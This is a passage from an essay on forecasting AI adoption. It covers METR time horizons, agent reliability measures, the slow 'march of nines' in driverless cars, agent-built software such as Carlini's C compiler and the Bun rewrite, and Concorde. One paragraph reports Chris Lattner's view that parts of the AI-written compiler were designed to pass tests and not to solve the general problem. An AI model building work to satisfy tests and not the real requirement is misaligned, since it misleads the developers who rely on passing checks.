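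These figures are less precise than they look. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model and had only estimated how long people would take on many of those. The human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too, since METR usually averages the times of the people who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

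The people METR timed also had little background knowledge of the projects. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish the task much sooner, so a forecaster should not read a two-hour horizon as two hours of an experienced employee's work.

Many uses need a success rate of 99% or more, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks could also change the result. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 98% on METR's 82 shortest tasks, which take people up to four minutes. If a design mistake made just one of those tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score below 99%.

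Anyone who runs their own test also needs many runs to show that a system is highly reliable. Ten flawless runs would make an impressive demonstration, yet they are compatible with a failure rate of one in four. Even a system with a true success rate of 98% has about a 13% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 99%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is at least 99.9%.

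### Whether failures arrive at a constant rate

In 2025 Ord proposed a simple way to convert one horizon into another. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. If its 50% horizon is *H*, it completes a task of length *t* with probability

2^(−*t*/*H*)

This formula also describes radioactive decay, with *H* as the half-life. It is the chain rule with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 0.32*H*, and the 99% horizon is about *H*/69.

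The model captures the general decline but overestimates reliability on short tasks. For GPT-5 it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. For an AI system with a 12-hour horizon, like Opus 4.6, it predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, more than three times the longest at the time. It also predicts that such a system would fail at most 0.4% of tasks that take people up to four minutes. Opus 4.6 failed about 2%, although one or two faulty tasks could account for the difference.

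The likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others, whereas Ord's model predicts a similar chance of success on all of them. Because an agent fails a few short tasks that are beyond it and completes a few long ones that suit it very well, its success rate falls more slowly with length than the model predicts. Ord also noted that people succeed at long tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply, which may be because they correct their mistakes as they go.

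The two approaches differ most at the high success rates that many buyers need. For GPT-5, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, while a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the measured 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 30 seconds. On an eight-hour task, the constant rate gives GPT-5 a 9% chance of success, and the curve gives 26%. All four figures are extrapolations, so a buyer who needs 99% should test the system on tasks as long as the job itself.

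One weakness of METR's curve is that it assumes each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies in the range where a small improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon a great deal.

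### Work that passes its tests but is not ready to use

When METR measures horizons, it counts a task as a success if the work passes an automatic test. In terms of the loss formula, such a test costs almost nothing to run but may miss many failures. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but when METR's staff reviewed a sample of the work, they found none that a project could have accepted as it stood. The code often lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own, or was poorly written. METR estimated that code that passed would still need 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have spent on the whole task.

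The agent had still saved time on those tasks, so the passes had some value. But a forecaster who used the 38% as *p* and the effort of running the tests as *v* would leave out most of the work involved.

That model is old, but newer ones have similar trouble when people judge their work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were almost level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations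 useful.

Success rates also vary widely within one company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures OpenAI published in November 2026. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but only 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. A model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be expected to complete well over half of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks.

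In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He starts from an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon on Google's, about nine minutes.

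The comparison overstates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from other benchmarks and is about as long as the best 50% horizon METR reported two months later. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also discusses the possibility that some of the internal tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks in a collection are impossible, no model can score 80% on it. Still, a ratio of 33 is large enough that a forecaster should expect the horizon on a company's ordinary work to be much shorter than on METR's tasks.

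### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their scepticism about claims made for AI, worked with Stephan Rabanser and others at Princeton to measure reliability separately from average accuracy. The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

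They ran every task five times under the same conditions, then reworded the instructions, made some of the agent's tools fail, and changed the format of its data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result. From these results they calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Their measure of consistent outcomes takes the success rate *p* on each task, calculates (2*p* − 1)², and averages the results. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. One failure in five attempts lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36.

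A high consistency score means little without high accuracy, since an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. Accuracy also limits how low consistency can be. An agent with 50% accuracy can have any consistency score from 0 to 1, but the lowest possible score is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. A buyer therefore learns most from the consistency score when an agent's accuracy is in the middle of the range.

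Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years, agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

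Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Customers word their requests in many ways, so a demonstration with one fixed wording can make an agent look more reliable than it is.

An agent's stated confidence can help people notice its failures only if it is higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but calibration alone isn't enough. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. Models' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench but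 not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

The safety results were more encouraging. Recent models broke the rules of τ-bench less often than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A company might not notice such a mistake until a customer complained, and might never notice if it was in the customer's favour.

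These findings come from two benchmarks, with one agent setup on each, and another AI model judged the safety violations. The overall score also depends on how the researchers weighted its parts, so a buyer should look at the measures that matter for the job. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reviews its code before using it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same agent could be unacceptable if it issued refunds without supervision.

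## Forecasting how fast reliability will improve

An agent that handles 90% of refunds correctly would have to cut its failures a hundredfold to reach 99.9%. Improvements like this vary far more in how long they take than price drops do. Cars took 25 years to go from steering themselves across the United States to carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In 2026, AI agents translated a half-million-line program into another programming language, and the new version was in daily use about six weeks after they started.

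### Across the United States in 1995

In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a modified Pontiac minivan. A program called RALPH used video images to find the road ahead and decide how far to turn the wheel. It steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98% of the distance, according to Automotive IQ's *Top Five*. The researchers steered the other 52 miles. They also handled the throttle and brake for the whole trip, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*.

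A share of the distance can't be compared directly with a crash rate, which counts events. To convert one into the other, a forecaster needs to know how many times the researchers took over. If they steered for a mile each time, they took over 52 times, or about once every 55 miles. If they steered for only a tenth of a mile, they took over about once every 5.5 miles.

A German team provided a better measure later that year. Its car drove more than 1,600 kilometres with both speed and steering under automatic control. *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* explains that the drive was meant to collect statistics on how well the system performed. The car averaged about nine kilometres (5.6 miles) between human interventions.

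American police record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles driven. One takeover every 55 miles is about 9,000 times as frequent. The comparison is rough, since many takeovers don't prevent a crash. But if even one in ten did, the minivan without takeovers would have crashed about 900 times as often as an ordinary driver. The trip was also easier than ordinary driving, because it was mostly on highways and a person controlled the speed.

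Pomerleau told Carnegie Mellon University (2015) that the researchers had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. On the drive's twentieth anniversary, he thought commercially available autonomous vehicles were "probably five or 10 years" away.

### From desert races to paid rides

The next famous demonstrations were races run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. None of the 15 vehicles finished, and the best got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's was the fastest. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to cover about 60 miles while obeying traffic rules and avoiding other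 cars. Six of the 11 finalists finished.

Progress from seven miles to 132 in 19 months looked extremely fast, and forecasts of when driverless cars would be available followed. In January 2008 General Motors, which had sponsored the winning car in 2007, said that driverless cars could be on the road by about 2018. Google hired several of the leading racers and started a project in 2009. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. In 2015 the project's director, Chris Urmson, hoped that his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough to drive in about four and a half years, would never need a driving licence.

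The races left out most of what makes driving hard. DARPA closed the courses to the public, chose the day and gave each team a few hours of driving. A vehicle could win by driving 60 miles without trouble, whereas a human driver typically goes hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes.

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. This was the first ride on public roads with nobody at the controls, and it showed that a driverless service was possible. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. It began charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, but most cars still had an employee in the driver's seat. Waymo did not open a service without drivers to the general public there until October 2020, five years after Mahan's ride and 25 after the trip to San Diego. Pomerleau's 1995 forecast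 was therefore about five years too early at best, while his 2015 forecast was right for taxis in one part of Arizona.

Waymo then grew slowly for several more years. It provided about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023, 50,000 a year later and 250,000 in April 2025. By February 2026 it provided more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Its fleet had grown to about 3,000 cars by the end of 2025.

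By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel. The company estimates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. But 127 million miles is too few to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death for us to be 95% confident that its death rate was lower.

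The cars also still fail in ways that careful people rarely do. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin and Atlanta drove past school buses that were stopped to let children off. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision work for driving from 2017 to 2022, explained the long delay in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and the next steps are 99%, 99.9% and so on. Karpathy said that "every single nine is a constant amount of work". By his rough count, the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

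Each added nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. If each one takes the same time, the wait is

years = (years per nine) × log₁₀(failure rate now / failure rate needed)

The minivan's takeovers had to become about 9,000 times rarer to match the human crash rate, an improvement of almost four nines. At Tesla's pace of about two years per nine, that would have taken about eight years from 1995. If driverless cars matched human drivers around 2020, each nine actually took about six years. The slower pace is not surprising, because few people worked on the problem before the DARPA races, and the task grew from steering on highways to doing all the driving in a city.

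Another estimate comes from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often a test driver has to take over. Google's cars went about 1,240 miles between reported takeovers in the period up to November 2015, and Waymo's went about 30,000 in 2020. That is a 24-fold improvement in five years, or about 3.6 years per nine. These reports are imperfect because each company decides which takeovers to count and where to drive.

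The formula explains why people who have a perfect ride are so often wrong about when self-driving cars will arrive. Karpathy had such a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. A car that fails once every 55 miles completes about 91% of five-mile rides without trouble, and one that fails once every 5,500 miles completes 99.9%. A passenger could hardly tell them apart from a single ride, even though the second car is two nines more reliable.

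Each nine may not take the same amount of work. The common failures disappear first, and those that remain are rarer and often stranger. Suppose a company has 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day. If something goes wrong every 1,000 miles, its engineers see ten failures a day. At one failure per 500,000 miles, they see one every 50 days. Reaching the next nine at the same pace therefore requires about ten times as much driving, or a simulator good enough to replace it. Waymo's growth made this easier, because by the summer of 2025 its cars were driving more than two million miles a week, enough to encounter a one-in-500,000-mile failure about every two days.

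Patel asked whether the comparison with cars was fair to other kinds of AI, since a mistake in most software doesn't kill anyone. Karpathy replied that software that many people depend on is like cars in this respect, because one mistake can expose the private data of millions. Several large programs that agents wrote in 2026 provide a test of that view.

### A browser and a compiler

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, announced that its agents had been building a web browser from scratch. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin), the company reports that hundreds of agents worked at the same time for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Some agents planned the work, others carried it out, and another judged at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor did not say how much the project cost, but said that its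 long-running experiments had used trillions of tokens.

Outsiders soon tried to run the browser. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) complained that the announcement came with no working version of the code, no build instructions and no reproducible demo. Cursor added instructions within days, and Willison got the browser to run (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but the buttons had no styling and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Willison was still impressed, as he had predicted that AI would produce something of this quality by 2029.

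The browser's size was a poor guide to its quality. Willison (2026) describes how another developer spent three days directing a single agent and got a basic browser in about 20,000 lines, compared with roughly 1.6 million for Cursor's. A maintainer of Servo, an established browser engine, posting as polyglotfacto, concluded that unsupervised AI could not write such an engine and that an expert in web standards should design it. Lin told Willison that Cursor had never meant the browser to be usable. The company had chosen the task because it was hard, had detailed specifications, and produced results people could check visually.

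A month later Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a more impressive result. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents without internet access wrote a compiler for the C programming language in two weeks, for just under $20,000. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. This one was 100,000 lines long and could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor. It also built the database programs SQLite and PostgreSQL and the video game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard compiler test suites Carlini tried.

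Agents can easily fix separate bugs in parallel, but Linux is one enormous program, so all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established compiler. A script compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve those files, and the script could narrow down the search by compiling some of them with GCC too. This let the agents work on different bugs at the same time.

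Carlini openly described the remaining problems. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode that limits this part of its code to 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler called GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration video. Even at its best setting, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC did with optimisation turned off. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) included the main qualification, "almost", in its title. Users also reported that on some machines the compiler couldn't find standard files and so failed on a one-line greeting program.

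In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner reviewed the code. Lattner, who created LLVM, a set of tools that many modern compilers depend on, was generally impressed but thought some of the design served to pass tests instead of solving the general problem. Carlini's experience supports that criticism. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked before, and attempts to remove several of the limitations failed.

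Neither project became a product, but both were experiments whose makers soon moved on, so this is weak evidence that the reliability of such programs improves slowly. Carlini had given the same task to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

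### Two rewrites that went into use

Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. It was originally written in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. The Rust language rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust.

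*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the rewrite took AI agents 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One translated a file while two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons the changes were wrong. Sumner spent most of that time monitoring the agents' output, and when something went wrong he usually changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used.

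The agents could check their work against Bun's existing tests, which were written in TypeScript and so didn't depend on the language Bun itself was written in. One full run on Linux covered about 60,000 tests in 4,174 files and checked nearly 1.4 million results. On the first complete run of the new version, 972 of the test files failed. Two days later, 23 did, so the failure rate had dropped from about 23% to 0.6%, a gain of 1.6 nines of reliability. All the files passed on Linux a day and a half after that, and on every supported system by 14 May.

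The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` skips that code in the version that users receive. One such check contained a step that the program needed, so a feature worked for the developers but broke for some users. Another fault lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached the limit.

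*Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) uses Bun as a warning about how little passing tests can prove. The new version contained 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, sections where Rust's compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory rules. Sumner replies that these blocks hold only about 4% of the code and that many are single calls to libraries in other languages. Both points are fair, but the tests showed only that the new Bun did what the old one did. The reason for the rewrite was memory safety, which the team had to pursue afterwards through security reviews, automated testing with random inputs, and further rewriting.

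Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public in an installed copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the tool uses the new version. Outside Anthropic, the database company Prisma launched a test service on the new Bun after finding that it fixed memory leaks and a connection problem.

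GitHub took a more gradual approach to rewriting the program that runs its Copilot agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarises the account of Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work. Agents translated the program from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The work used about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub thought it would once have taken a team a year or two.

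The team replaced one component at a time, so the old and new parts had to work together throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 changes, each with automatic tests and human review. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the migration, so users were running some of the new code long before the work was finished. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that headlines about "one engineer" left out the colleagues who reviewed the changes and connected the program to other software. Even with their help, no human read all 800,000 lines.

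### What separates fast from slow

People have suggested four explanations for such differences: developers may have an existing program to check against, failures may be cheap and harmless, developers may learn quickly from each failure, and the environment may stay the same. The cases fit some of these explanations better than others.

| Project | What developers could check against | Harm from a failure in testing | Time to see a failure | Result |
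|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Traffic laws, recorded human driving | Injury or death | Weeks or more for rare ones | Public driverless service 25 years after the 1995 drive |
| Cursor's browser | Web standards, how pages look | None | Minutes | Ran with visible faults |
| C compiler | GCC, standard tests | None | Minutes | Built Linux with some help from GCC |
| Bun | Old program and its tests | None | Minutes | In use about six weeks after the start |
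| Copilot software | Old program, replaced in parts | None before release | Minutes | Entered use in stages over 14.5 weeks |

In all four software projects, unlike with the cars, failures did little harm and feedback came quickly. When an agent broke one of Bun's tests, it wasted only a little computing time, and the agents could try a repair at once. They saved as many as 695 sets of changes in an hour. A company testing cars has to pay someone to sit in each one and prevent the failures it most needs to learn about. One bad failure can also stop the work altogether. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's main rival, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the service the following year.

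Reliability can improve slowly even when failures are harmless. OpenAI's robot hand could drop its Rubik's cube in simulation with almost no consequences, but the physical hand still failed most attempts at the hardest scrambles. Engineers could learn how the network handled a real cube only through slow trials with a delicate machine.

In all four software projects, failures did little harm and feedback was quick, so those two features can't explain why only Bun and GitHub's program went into use. The best explanation is that these two started from an existing program. A specification describes what a browser should do, and GCC can show whether a compiled program ought to work, but neither gives the agents a design. Bun's agents had both a design to copy file by file and a very thorough set of tests. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents for this reason, but adds that agents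 miss the old program's hidden behaviour, which describes Bun's 19 faults well.

There are other possible explanations. Sumner used a newer and stronger model than Carlini did, spent eight times as much, and intended to release the result. A smaller project is some evidence that the stronger model is not the full explanation. In February 2026, the same month as the C compiler, the Ladybird browser's developers announced that they had used agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust (quoted in Willison, 2026). They required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte, and reported no new faults after two weeks of work. But they directed the agents through hundreds of small instructions, so close supervision may partly explain the result.

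An existing program is not necessary either. *Harness Engineering* describes a software product that a small team at OpenAI started from an empty repository in August 2025. Over five months, its agents wrote about a million lines of code, and the team shipped the product without writing any by hand. The engineers spent their time specifying what they wanted and building ways for the agents to test it. The project took much longer than Bun's 11 days, although the two programs are too different for an exact comparison. An existing program appears to save people the work of building a good check themselves.

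Cloudflare's rebuild of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, falls between these cases. According to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*, one engineer used AI to reproduce 94% of the framework's programming interface in a week, spending about $1,100 on tokens, and a US government website was already using the result when Cloudflare announced it. Cloudflare credited thorough documentation, an existing set of tests, a good foundation to build on and better models, and thought the project would have gone much worse if any one of them had been missing. Soon afterwards, engineers at the company that develops Next.js reported several security flaws in the new version. Its tests had checked whether websites worked, so they could miss flaws that leaked data without breaking the site.

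The evidence for an unchanging environment is weaker. GitHub's engineers kept adding features to the Copilot software throughout the conversion, and the agents could keep up because the code recorded every change and tests could show what it had affected. Car companies have no such record of changes on the street, and they get no warning before a power cut turns off the traffic lights or a school bus stops at an unusual angle. Whether developers find out about a change before it causes a failure seems to matter more than whether the environment changes.

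Karpathy's rule holds in these cases in a modified form. Each nine may well take a similar amount of work, but 64 agents with a thorough set of tests can do that work in a day or two, while engineers waiting for rare events on public roads may need years. Progress is this fast only for failures that the tests can detect. Once Bun passed all its tests, its developers learned about the remaining faults from reviews, random testing and users, as other developers do.

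### Reading these signs in a new demonstration

A forecaster can start by asking what a failure would look like and who would notice it. If a computer can detect nearly every failure that matters to users within minutes, reliability is likely to improve quickly. If it can detect only some of them, the forecaster needs a separate estimate for the rest, with much slower improvement. METR's time horizons are based mainly on tasks with automatic tests, so they reflect the faster kind of progress.

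The best evidence of how fast reliability is improving is two results from the same test on different dates. The time per nine is the time between the results divided by log₁₀ of the ratio of the earlier failure rate to the later one. If an agent failed 8% of a company's test cases in March and 2% in September, it gained 0.6 of a nine in six months, or one nine every ten months. Both tests must use similar cases and enough of them. The jump from seven miles in the 2004 desert race to 132 in 2005 was a poor basis for a forecast because the two races used different courses, each lasted a single day, and most of the vehicles were new.

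When there is only one demonstration, the forecaster has to use the rate of improvement from a comparable case. Karpathy's experience at Tesla, Waymo's reports to California and the whole period from 1995 to 2020 suggest two to six years per added nine of reliability for machines that move among the public. For software with a thorough automatic check, Bun suggests days, but that is one exceptionally favourable case, so weeks would be a safer assumption. Most AI work in offices falls between the two, with failures that hurt nobody physically but take a person time to find.

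Suppose an agent has converted a company's old payroll program into a modern language, and the new version calculates 99% of last year's payslips correctly. The company wants no more than one error in 100,000, which is three more nines. The old program can supply the right answer for every past payslip within minutes, so the new version might reach that level on past cases in a few weeks. But unusual cases, such as a new tax rule or an employee who moves abroad, will appear only over time. The company could run both programs side by side for several months before turning off the old one, so a reasonable forecast for full use is between six months and a year.

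Now suppose that a robot has lifted a volunteer out of a hospital bed safely in 95 of 100 attempts, and that a hospital would accept one dangerous lift in 100,000. The failure rate has to fall by a factor of 5,000, or 3.7 nines. If each nine takes two to six years, the improvement will take between 7 and 22 years. There is no old program to supply the right answer, a failure can injure a patient, and a ward performs so few lifts that engineers will seldom see the rare failures.

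The estimate would change if the robot's makers found a faster way to learn, such as practising on weighted dummies all night, provided that the dummies slip and grab hold as patients do. It would also change if they chose an easier job, as Waymo did when it opened its first driverless service on the dry, wide streets around Phoenix, years before it carried the public on freeways. A robot that moves only calm patients of average weight, with a nurse ready to stop it, might need two fewer nines than one that works alone. At the same rates, that would bring its first use forward by 4 to 12 years.

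## Finding the obstacles outside the machine

A machine that works dependably at a known price can still go almost unused, or it can be widely used without having the effect people predicted. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, but only two airlines ever bought it. About half of American radiologists now use AI, yet hospitals can't hire enough radiologists. To predict either outcome, a forecaster would have had to consider the laws, customers and other work around the machine.

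### Concorde

Britain and France built Concorde. It first flew in 1969, entered service in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the time an ordinary jet took. Airlines at one point held options on more than 70 aircraft, but only British Airways and Air France took any, and they had 14 between them.

In 1962 the two governments expected to spend £150 million to £170 million on development. They spent well over £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Divided among 14 aircraft, even £1 billion comes to more than £70 million each, so taxpayers in both countries had to pay most of the development cost. A larger fleet would have reduced this fixed cost per aircraft, but it would have done much less to reduce the cost of fuel.

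In level flight, the engines have to overcome drag, which equals the aircraft's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. The fuel needed to carry one seat for one kilometre is therefore proportional to

weight per seat / (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency)

An aircraft that flies faster than sound outruns the pressure waves that would otherwise start moving the air out of its way. The air piles up into shock waves instead, and creating them takes energy. At twice the speed of sound, Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio was about 7, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747. Concorde's slim body kept the shock waves small but had room for only about 100 seats, so the aircraft weighed about 1.85 tonnes per seat at take-off, twice as much as a 747. Together, these differences would mean almost five times as much fuel per seat, but Concorde's engines were unusually efficient at that speed, so it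 used about four times as much.

The price of an ARC score fell because most of the money spent on o3 went on a thousand repetitions that a better model could skip. Concorde's running costs did not fall in the same way, because most of its fuel went on work that flying at Mach 2 requires.

The shock waves also caused the legal obstacle, because people on the ground hear them as a sonic boom. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, after the public complained of annoyance and damage from military test flights, according to Aerospace America. Many other countries had similar rules. Concorde could not carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific without stopping, so its only lasting market was the North Atlantic.

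The order of events suggests that fuel mattered more than the ban. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect and well before that autumn's oil crisis. Pan Am complained of Concorde's short range, small payload and high running costs. But the airlines had expected a ban, so the timing doesn't rule it out as a cause.

After the British government wrote off Concorde's development cost, British Airways made an operating profit on it for years by selling expensive tickets to travelers who wanted to save time. A forecaster in 1969 would have been right to predict that supersonic passenger flights would exist in 1990, but wrong to predict that they would be ordinary.

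The legal obstacle may soon disappear. President Trump ordered the removal of regulatory barriers to supersonic flight in June 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In the summer of 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*, a proposal to replace the speed ban with a noise limit. The rule would cap the pressure from a boom at 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level (AIN, 2026). Concorde's boom measured about 1.9, or 17 times as much. The FAA hopes to finish this rule and another on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*.

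An aircraft can meet the limit by flying only a little faster than sound. At speeds up to about Mach 1.3, depending on the weather, the warmer air lower down bends the shock waves back upwards before they reach the ground. Boom Supersonic plans for Overture, the airliner it is developing, to fly at Mach 1.7. It would have to fly well below that speed over land, so passengers would save less time there than over the sea.

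Overture is also late. United Airlines agreed in 2021 to buy 15, subject to conditions, and Boom had aimed for 2029. In October 2026 United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "It's not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Boom first ran a prototype of the core of Overture's engine that November. The same core will drive gas turbines for AI data centres, and Boom expects to sell those turbines first (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026). A new noise rule would give Overture more routes but would not reduce its drag. A forecaster should therefore raise the chance of some supersonic service more than the chance that most passengers will fly supersonic.

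### The Picturephone

AT&T showed its Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen and camera, at the New York World's Fair in 1964. It also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. According to Flashbak, people made 71 calls in the first six months and none in the booths' final year.

AT&T nevertheless launched a service for homes and offices in Pittsburgh in 1970, at $160 a month ($947 in 2012 money, according to The Verge Today). Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. After a year, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. The service never had more than about 500 subscribers and had faded away by 1974. AT&T had spent about $500 million on development.

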